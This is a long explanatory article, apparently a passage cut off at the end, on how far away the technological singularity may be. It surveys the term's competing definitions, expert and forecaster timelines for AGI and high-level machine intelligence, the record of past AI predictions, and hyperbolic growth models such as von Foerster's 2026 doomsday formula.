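# How far away is the technological singularity? Expert estimates and the breakthroughs said to be missing

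## What the singularity is and why its definition changes the date

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technology changes too fast for people to predict or control. In most versions, the cause is artificial intelligence (AI) that has become better than people at designing AI. Some heads of AI companies believe it began in 2026. Other forecasters expect it around the middle of the century or several hundred years from now, and some researchers think it will never come. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about how quickly AI will improve, but also, to a surprising extent, because they use "singularity" to mean different events.

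### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the term "technological singularity" to that usage, with the rate of progress as the function.

In *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), an obituary of his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation they had about the ever faster progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Later writers often quote the line as von Neumann's, but it is Ulam's paraphrase of an undated conversation, and it doesn't mention intelligent machines.

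The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism behind the singularity in 1959, according to the chronology in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), and named it in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century, which did not happen.

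Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the word popular. He was first concerned with storytelling. In a 1983 passage reprinted in Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, he complained that the singularity made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected the technical means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising things "within thirty years" for thirty years, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he allowed for four routes: AI, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain.

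Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and he thought von Neumann had still been talking about normal progress. Vinge wrote that if the singularity never came, engineers would end up with very powerful hardware that they could not push further, and no machine would ever wake up. The window he predicted has four years left.

*The Singularity Is Near* (2005), by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, describes something broader, a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He expects people to merge with their machines rather than be left behind by them. He dates the singularity to 2045, based on the long-run growth of computing power. His date for AI that can do whatever a person can is 2029, sixteen years earlier. He told the radio programme Science Friday that he had made that prediction in 1999.

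### Three events under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, complained that people were mashing separate theories into "Singularity paste". In *Models of singularity extended abstract* (2011), Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists accelerating change, self-improving technology, the intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence and a prediction horizon as distinct meanings of the singularity, each with its own proponents. Three of these matter most for estimating its date.

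**An intelligence explosion** is what Good meant, and the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats this as the usual modern meaning. Good's argument doesn't settle whether improvements would keep coming, because each may be harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky describes the condition as a chain reaction in which each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average is *k*, one initial improvement leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. If *k* is 0.8, the total never exceeds 5 and progress stops. If *k* is 1.1, the total grows until it reaches physical limits.

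An intelligence explosion would mean that AI systems design their successors, with each round coming faster or going further than the last, without a growing supply of human help. AI that merely makes human researchers twice as productive would not qualify, because that is a single increase in speed. Even under this definition, the date depends on the type of explosion. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes an explosion driven by better software alone from one that also needs AI to improve chip designs, and from one that needs AI to improve chip manufacture too. The software explosion has the shortest delays and will probably come first, while the manufacturing one has to wait for people or machines to build factories.

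Vinge uses "singularity" to mean **a horizon beyond which prediction fails**, where existing models of the world become useless. As Yudkowsky explains the reasoning, a person must play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move. The strong form of this claim seems to go too far, because a spectator who can't predict a single move can still predict that Deep Blue will beat an amateur. It is also hard to name an observation that would settle whether the horizon has arrived. Forecasts would have to start failing in fields where they used to succeed, and people would still argue about whose forecasts counted. Because the definition is so vague, anyone can claim that the singularity has begun, and the claim is hard to refute.

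**Explosive growth.** Here the evidence would be in economic statistics. The world economy grows at roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. At 10% a year it would double in seven. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reviewed the mathematical models and concluded that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. A simple equation shows why. Let output *x* grow at the rate

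d*x*/d*t* = *a x*^(1+*ε*)

where *a* is the starting growth rate, *x* begins at 1 and *ε* measures how much growth feeds on itself. If *ε* is zero, this is ordinary exponential growth, which never reaches infinity. For any *ε* above zero, *x* becomes infinite after 1/(*aε*) years. Starting from 3% growth, that is 333 years for *ε* = 0.1 and 67 years for *ε* = 0.5. No real economy can become infinite, so the year marks where the model stops applying. Kurzweil concedes as much about his own version: the growth rates stay finite, and only look vertical to people who have not merged with machines. His singularity is therefore not one in the mathematician's sense.

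People need a practical threshold in place of infinite growth, and they choose very different ones. Annual growth above 10% would be extraordinary. Doubling physical output every year would be far more extreme, and would require mines, power stations and robots that take time to build.

These three events could arrive years apart. Software could improve explosively inside a few data centres before there was much effect on national accounts. Growth could also reach 10% through the wide use of AI no cleverer than people, which Vinge would not have accepted as a singularity. Yudkowsky points out that the strong versions of these definitions contradict each other. For example, extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the claim that the future after that arrival is unpredictable and the claim that progress will then speed up.

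### AGI, superintelligence and the round-ups that mix them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Brundage (2015) gives a similar definition in a review of the book by philosopher Nick Bostrom that made the term familiar. Both terms describe kinds of machine, while the singularity is a change in the world that such machines might cause. AGI could arrive without a singularity and only speed up ordinary progress.

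Definitions of AGI vary too. *AGI/Singularity*, Cem Dilmegani's round-up of predictions for the research firm AIMultiple, collects several. OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, defines "minimal AGI" as a system that reliably does the cognitive tasks an average person can do, without failures that would surprise us in a person. A system could meet this definition and still be incapable of a major scientific discovery. Legg gives minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

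Dilmegani's round-up, which he updated in November 2026, is also the clearest example of the confusion. He defines AGI as AI that matches human abilities across all tasks. He then says a chart built largely from AGI forecasts shows "the anticipated year of the singularity", and later gives AGI as another name for the singularity. An earlier edition was titled *When will singularity happen? 1700 expert opinions of AGI*. He lists Kurzweil's date as 2045 among other people's forecasts for AGI, although Kurzweil's own date for AGI is 2029.

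Dilmegani also lists a survey about the singularity as one on "AGI timing". In that survey, the research firm Emerj asked 32 AI researchers about the singularity, which it defined as computer intelligence surpassing human intelligence with profound consequences for society. Emerj's *When Will We Reach the Singularity?* compares the results with a larger survey of 352 researchers, documented in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The larger survey asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, rather than AGI or the singularity. Emerj replaced HLMI with "singularity", arguing that the two definitions matched, and reported even odds by 2061. Dilmegani reports the same survey as even odds of AGI by 2060.

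The estimated date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is now also quoted as a date for AGI and for an intelligence explosion. It is probably too late for AGI, because HLMI requires machines to do physical work and cost less than people, and it may be too early for an intelligence explosion, because HLMI does not require runaway improvement to follow.

Journalists repeat this confusion of AGI with the singularity. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* drew on an earlier edition of the AIMultiple analysis, described AGI as having "superhuman intelligence", and used AGI surveys to date the singularity. In Discover magazine, Avery Hurt used a 2018 paper based on the HLMI survey to give odds that people now alive will see an "AI singularity". A January 2026 Popular Mechanics headline suggested that humanity might reach the singularity within three months, and the story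 under it switched between the singularity and AGI.

### How to read a timeline

A careful forecast, or timeline, gives a probability for each year. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened. It is not a deadline, and usually not the most likely year. Live Science got this wrong when it reported that a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers put AGI at 2040 "at the latest". According to Dilmegani's current summary, the survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, which leaves an equal chance that it comes later or never.

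The small probabilities far from the median can matter more than the median. Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record in competitions, gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 50% by 2041 and 90% by 2164. Anyone who remembers only 2041 misses the 10% chance that AGI was imminent and the 10% chance that it arrives after 2164 or never.

High percentages in forecasts are easy to misread. In a 2012 and 2013 survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller, the median participant gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Emerj at one point reported the second figure as half the participants being 90% sure that human-level AI would not arrive until after 2075, which is almost the reverse.

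The median date also depends on whether a survey counts people who answer "never". In Emerj's own survey, 45% of respondents chose a date before 2060, 34% chose a later date, and 21% thought the singularity would probably never occur. The median falls after 2060 if everyone is counted, but before 2060 if the "never" group is excluded, because 57% of the remaining respondents chose a date before then. A forecast that assumes AGI will occur leaves out the same group, so it looks earlier than an unconditional one.

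Treating an AGI date as a singularity date also ignores any time between the two. Participants in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 10% chance that AI would greatly surpass humans within two years of human-level AI, and a 75% chance within thirty years.

*Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, a late 2025 poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how these points combine. The forum is a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, many of whom worry about AI. The poll asked for the median year in which AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that human experts do (AGI), and for the median year of the singularity. The median answers were 2035 and 2038.5, which on the face of it puts the singularity three and a half years after AGI.

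That figure is imprecise because voters had to pick from 21 options, which included 2035, 2037 and 2040 but no years between them. The 2038.5 is the midpoint of 2037 and 2040. The poll's author estimated that a continuous scale would have put AGI at about 2034. The singularity question allowed several definitions, including a limit to prediction and explosive economic growth. One commenter took the singularity to mean physical resources doubling every year or faster, and so placed it years after AGI. Members of LessWrong, a related forum, had given medians of 2030 and 2040 in an earlier survey, a gap of ten years.

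The gap between two medians can also differ from the time a typical voter expects to wait. Suppose three people expect AGI in 2030, 2035 and 2037, and the singularity in 2040, 2036 and 2045 respectively. The medians are 2035 and 2040, five years apart, but the individual waits are ten years, one year and eight years, with a median of eight. Something similar happened with the poll's third question, on when the world would "get crazy". The median date was about one year after the median for AGI, but when the author matched each person's answers, the wait was about three years.

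The voters also weren't a random sample. They chose to take part, and the author suspected that people who work on AI were more likely to vote and had shorter timelines than the rest of the forum. One commenter put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 below one in ten thousand. The poll gives a decent picture of its voters' views but is weak evidence about when anything will happen.

### How current AI models learn

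People often disagree about these dates because they disagree about whether the current way of building AI can reach AGI. The leading systems are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast collection of numbers called weights, which training adjusts.

The first stage is pretraining. The network processes far more text than any person could read in a lifetime, much of it from the internet, and repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. Over trillions of predictions, the network learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help it predict what comes next.

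Developers then train the model further, partly on examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring system rewards the better attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make similar attempts more likely. This works best where a computer can check the result, as with a mathematical proof or a program that must pass tests. In other fields, people or another model must score the attempts, which is less reliable.

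After the company releases the model, the weights normally stay fixed. The model can still use information supplied during a conversation, so a user can paste in a manual for an unfamiliar machine and get sensible answers about it. Some products also save notes from one conversation and insert them into the next, but this doesn't change the weights. A model that has spent a month on somebody's accounts has therefore not become a better accountant the way a trainee would. To build new experience into the weights, the developer has to train the model again.

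## What surveys and forecasting groups say, and how past predictions fared

The researchers who build and study these models disagree about how far the method can go. Since 2016 the research project AI Impacts has run four surveys asking them for dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the best documented one, from October 2023. Taken together, its 2,778 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that outdo people at every task, a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey. These figures predate most of what current models can do, but they still show how much an expert's date depends on the wording of the question.

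### How AI Impacts gets its dates

AI Impacts emailed people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered them $50 each to take part. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 15% of the 18,459 people with working addresses responded. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were about 30% less likely than average to respond. Each person saw only part of the questionnaire, and 1,714 gave dates for HLMI. AI Impacts asked them when HLMI would be feasible, even if nobody adopted it, and told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Their answers therefore don't account for the chance that, say, a war delays research for a decade.

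Each respondent gave three estimates, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves. The average curve gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

An average like this can hide a deep split. Suppose half the respondents are sure that HLMI will arrive in the 2030s, and the other half are sure that it won't arrive before 2100. The average curve climbs to 50% by 2040 and then stays flat for sixty years, so a few changed answers could move the 50% date from 2040 to 2100. The real answers were less extreme, but still very spread out. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both involve judgement calls.

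### Two questions, 69 years apart

AI Impacts asked a separate group of 774 respondents about the "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answer was 2116, 69 years later than the date for HLMI.

This is odd because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. If anything, full automation should come first. AI Impacts assigned people to the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views about AI.

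To the extent that both questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, a difference in answers caused by how a question is asked. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes it. The order of the questions may matter. Before giving a date for full automation, people had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Somebody who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than somebody asked about "every task" in the abstract. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue undisturbed, but that difference seems unlikely to add seven decades.

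A smaller change in wording also made a large difference. Half of the HLMI group gave years for set probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for set years. The first half's answers put even odds of HLMI at 17 years away, around 2040, and the second half's put them at 34 years, around 2057. AI Impacts also asked people how much of the way to human-level performance their own field had come since they joined it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 years.

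The same community, in the same month, dated roughly the same event to 2040, 2042, 2057 or 2116. The 2047 figure depends on one wording and one way of averaging, so it does not by itself show what AI researchers believe. Changes between surveys are more informative, because the wording stayed nearly the same.

### The newest survey

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The date for HLMI had moved to 2042 and the date for full automation to 2098, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

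| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(Some articles give the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059, the figure in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), an early report.)

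The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, by 13 years over the next year or so, when ChatGPT launched, and then by another five. The full-automation date moved 28 years later and then 66 years earlier. Such large swings suggest that many respondents had no settled view of the twenty-second century and were giving a general impression of how AI was progressing.

The newest answers were already 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and only 10% of the people it contacted replied. The survey also probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its names. These researchers know the most about unreleased models, but they also have a financial interest in AI going well, so it is hard to say which way their absence biases the result.

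### After human-level machines

HLMI is not a singularity. Three survey questions about what would follow HLMI come closest to dating a singularity, and about 300 people answered each of them in 2023.

In one question, respondents judged how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly right. The argument is that if AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer was "about even chance", but more respondents put the probability at 40% or below (47%) than above 60% (29%).

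The other two questions assumed that HLMI exists. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technology would improve dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years. The median chances that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously.

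These answers give a rough date for a tenfold speed-up. A straight line from 20% at two years after HLMI to 80% at thirty years crosses 50% at about sixteen years. Adding that to 2047 gives about 2063. The newer HLMI date gives 2058, if opinion about the aftermath has not changed. These dates are approximate because adding medians does not give an exact result, as the Effective Altruism Forum poll showed. The typical surveyed researcher's view is still far from that of the heads of AI companies who believe the singularity has begun.

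*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found a similar divide in interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They mostly agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, then at mathematics, and eventually at developing AI. The researchers disagreed about what would happen after that, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading companies.

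### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to track whether individuals change their minds, which a one-off survey can't show. Every month, the institute questions AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments.

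*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's first report, found that most experts expected far less progress than the heads of AI companies did. There was also a problem with one of its main questions, in which panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute then reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

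A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), objected that forecasters had been asked not for that probability but for the percentage of the panel that would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best match for what had happened. The two can differ greatly. A forecaster who is certain that the outcome will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid would answer 23%, even while thinking that the scenario as described has almost no chance. A world well short of the rapid description might also be closer to it than to the moderate one, and so count as its "best match". The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the criticism and, according to an update under its *Introducing LEAP* (2025), rewrote the passage to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid".

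In spring 2026 the panel directly considered AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

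The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI comes this century. With an 80% chance that it does, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

This date is also hard to reconcile with the AI Impacts survey. LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical work and allows the system to cost five times as much as a person, so AGI should arrive well before HLMI. Yet LEAP's experts expect it eight years later than researchers in the newest AI Impacts survey expect HLMI, even before counting the 20% who doubt it will arrive at all. LEAP's definition also requires that the product be on sale and that most of a panel agree it qualifies, which would add some delay. Most of the difference probably comes from who answered and how the organisers phrased the question.

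The panel's members have raised their expectations. The institute asked them twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040, using a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver on which electricity rates 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The typical expert therefore expects AI to be about as important as electricity by 2040, which would be an enormous change but not a singularity.

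### Metaculus and a small poll from October 2026

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions and have them scored, give considerably earlier dates. In the second half of 2026, their median answer to Anthony's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was November 2030, with the middle half of the forecast running from March 2028 to October 2036. To qualify, a system must, among other things, pass a two-hour test in which judges try to tell it from a person, and assemble a complicated model car. The median had been June 2033 in late October 2025, so it moved more than two and a half years earlier in under a year.

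Metaculus also has a question on a "weakly general" system, which has to pass easier tests. Its median has moved both earlier and later. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years sooner than the forecasters had expected in early 2020. That month passed, the question stayed open, and the median is now September 2027.

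A third question is how long it will take to get from weak AGI to superintelligence. The median is 28 months, with a middle range from about eight months to almost ten years. Adding 28 months to September 2027 puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the site's date for general AI, which must be able to assemble a model car. The contradiction partly reflects who answered, since about 1,900 people forecast general AI and only 357 forecast the step to superintelligence. It also shows that adding one median to another is an unreliable way to build a timeline.

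In the most recent survey of researchers, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had worked on AI papers in the first nine days of October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% of them thought AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. It also reports that 52% believed AGI still needed a fundamental discovery, which fits with a 2025 survey by the AI society AAAI in which 76% doubted that scaling up current approaches would be enough. If the Cybernews figures are right, at least 18% of the respondents must expect both a fundamental discovery and AGI within five years, so people who think a breakthrough is missing do not necessarily think AGI is far away. A sample of 103 volunteers is too small and self-selected to support much more than that.

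### The early predictions

Artificial intelligence has a long record of failed predictions. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, which he expected before the end of the twentieth century, did not appear either.

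These were leading experts talking about their own subject. Their early programs could prove theorems in logic and play decent draughts, which people find hard, so the experts assumed that programs would soon do what people find easy. Seeing, walking and understanding a children's story turned out to be much harder. Anyone who infers from a model's skill at mathematics that it will soon be able to do everything else still risks a similar mistake.

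One popular explanation for such dates is wishful thinking. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed that colleagues who predicted that people would upload their minds into computers tended to predict this would happen around their seventieth birthdays, early enough for them to avoid dying. The journalist Joel Garreau made a similar observation, and the writer Kevin Kelly named the pattern the Maes-Garreau law.

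Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested it in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950 and, where they knew the predictor's age, compared the predicted year with the year in which that person could expect to die. If the law were true, most predictions would fall shortly before the expected death. Only about a fifth fell within five years of it on either side, so the law failed. (The best-known date of all doesn't fit well either, as Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, although he expects medicine to keep him alive.)

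Armstrong and Sotala found that more than a third of the predictions placed human-level AI between 15 and 25 years ahead, whatever year the predictor was writing in. Predictors may favor that distance because it is close enough to be exciting but too far away for anyone to check soon. AI Impacts' newest date for HLMI, 18 years after the survey, falls within that range, but its 2016 date was 45 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates looked no different from other people's. Grace later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed with her.

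### When progress came early

Recent forecasts, by contrast, have mostly predicted slower AI progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts were more accurate but still underestimated it.

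In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. The experts on LEAP were more optimistic, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that a quarter of these experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, about 28 years before the survey's median estimate, although formal validation could take several years.

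Other forecasts also underestimated progress, though by smaller margins. Todd, who is on the LEAP panel, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected a lower score, but the score in September was 94%. LEAP also forecast the results of METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how many hours a human expert would need. In spring 2026 the median expert expected models to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

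The researchers' large error on mathematics does not necessarily mean they are decades out on HLMI too, because mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well, while HLMI also covers plumbing, nursing and every other job where checking the work is slow or difficult. The surveyed researchers also haven't always underestimated the pace of progress. Of the 18 milestones AI Impacts asked about in 2016, the researchers surveyed in 2023 placed 15 later than their predecessors had. Todd also notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

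The heads of AI companies have a mixed record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true. The misses include the claims that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that it would be writing 90% of code. Todd judges the company heads less harshly. He thinks anyone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to eighteen would have done well. The two verdicts are compatible, because a prediction that comes true a year late is a miss on the ledger but still close enough to help with planning. Todd also rates *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, among the most accurate forecasts, with events running at 70% to 90% of its pace. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, according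 to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

### How far the forecasts can be trusted

Accurate short-term forecasts don't show who is right about the long term. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later had predicted the events of 2025 about equally well. Two forecasters can agree on next year's benchmark scores and disagree completely about how much those scores matter. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, differ in this way, so scoring their benchmark predictions for next year would do little to settle their disagreement.

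Superforecasters also earned their reputation on short-range questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, which found that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. A forecast for 2047 looks much further ahead, and nobody has a scored record of forecasting new technologies twenty years out that is long enough to show skill.

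Forecasts of a singularity are also hard to check because nothing like it has ever happened. Meteorologists can check whether it rains on 70% of the days to which they give a 70% chance, but HLMI and an intelligence explosion can each arrive for the first time only once. If 2027 ends without HLMI, that will not show that the 10% chance researchers gave it in 2023 was wrong. Grace and colleagues also warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

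The surveys do establish that informed opinion varies widely. In LEAP's forecasts, about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Claims that "the experts" expect AGI by 2030, or rule it out, are therefore false.

A forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next year should move it now, so a good forecaster's revisions should be about as likely to go later as earlier. The researchers' date for HLMI has moved earlier in every survey since 2016, and by a lot in the last two. They seem to be adjusting too slowly, which is a reason to think that 2042 is still somewhat late. The revisions are weaker evidence about a singularity, because the median chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years of HLMI stayed at 20% between 2016 and 2023, while the date for HLMI moved fourteen years earlier.

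## Dates read off long-run growth curves

Some forecasters extend a historical curve instead of relying on expert opinion. They fit an equation to long-run data on population, economic output or computing power, then calculate when the curve reaches infinity or some level that would amount to a singularity. Their dates run from 2004 to about 2150. One of the best known, 13 November 2026, has just passed.

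### Why some curves have an end date

A quantity that grows exponentially grows by the same percentage every year, so each doubling takes as long as the last. Reaching infinity would take infinitely many doublings of equal length, so exponential growth never reaches it.

The outcome changes if the percentage rises along with the total. Suppose a population *N* grows at the rate *kN*, so that a population twice as large has twice the percentage growth. The number of people added each year is the rate times the population:

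d*N*/d*t* = *kN*²

Dividing both sides by *N*² shows that 1/*N* falls by the same amount, *k*, every year. If the population starts at *N*₀, then after *t* years

1/*N* = 1/*N*₀ − *kt*

This quantity falls steadily, so it reaches zero at *t* = 1/(*kN*₀), when *N* becomes infinite. Since *kN*₀ is the initial growth rate, a population that starts out growing at 2% a year has 1/0.02 = 50 years left. It doubles in 25 years, again in 12.5 and again in 6.25, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to 50 years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. With weaker feedback, *N* still becomes infinite at a finite date, but later, as the growth equation given earlier shows.

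### Doomsday on Friday the 13th

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They argued that a human population might grow faster as it gets larger, because people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at feeding and protecting itself. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food.

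They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula:

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Here *t* is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly the simple hyperbola above. The curve typically missed the population estimates by about 7%. Its denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026. The paper's joke was that by then people would be squeezed to death rather than starve.

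The exact day was part of the joke, since the estimate had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster was also a stage magician. The News International's *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026) quotes the historian Alan MacEachern, who thinks von Foerster used an absurd conclusion to draw attention to a serious matter.

The formula worked surprisingly well for a long time. According to UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), MacEachern found it more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than most demographers' forecasts. In 1987 Umpleby published an article titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Population fell behind the curve from about 1993. When the date passed, the world's population was roughly 8.3 billion and growing by a little over 0.8% a year. The formula gives about 205 billion for 1 January 2026, with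 the population more than doubling every year.

Population growth had begun to slow decades earlier. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, puts the peak rate at 2.1% in 1968 and notes that it has since halved, while the biologist Joel Cohen dates the peak to the early 1960s. The usual explanation is that a feedback loop broke. For most of history, more people meant more ideas, which meant more food, which meant more people. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Roodman did his work, dates the break to about 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they got richer, so more output no longer led to more people to have ideas.

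The curve fitted nineteen centuries of data and kept working for three decades after publication, but its long-run prediction was still wrong. A good fit shows that some process has been operating, but it doesn't show that the process will continue. People who expect a singularity now generally point to AI as a reason it might continue, since AI might turn economic output back into researchers without anyone having more children.

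### Kurzweil's thresholds

Ray Kurzweil derives his dates by extrapolating the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys. According to РИА Новости's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), he holds that this amount doubles roughly every year. When engineers reach the limits of one technology, he expects another to replace it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

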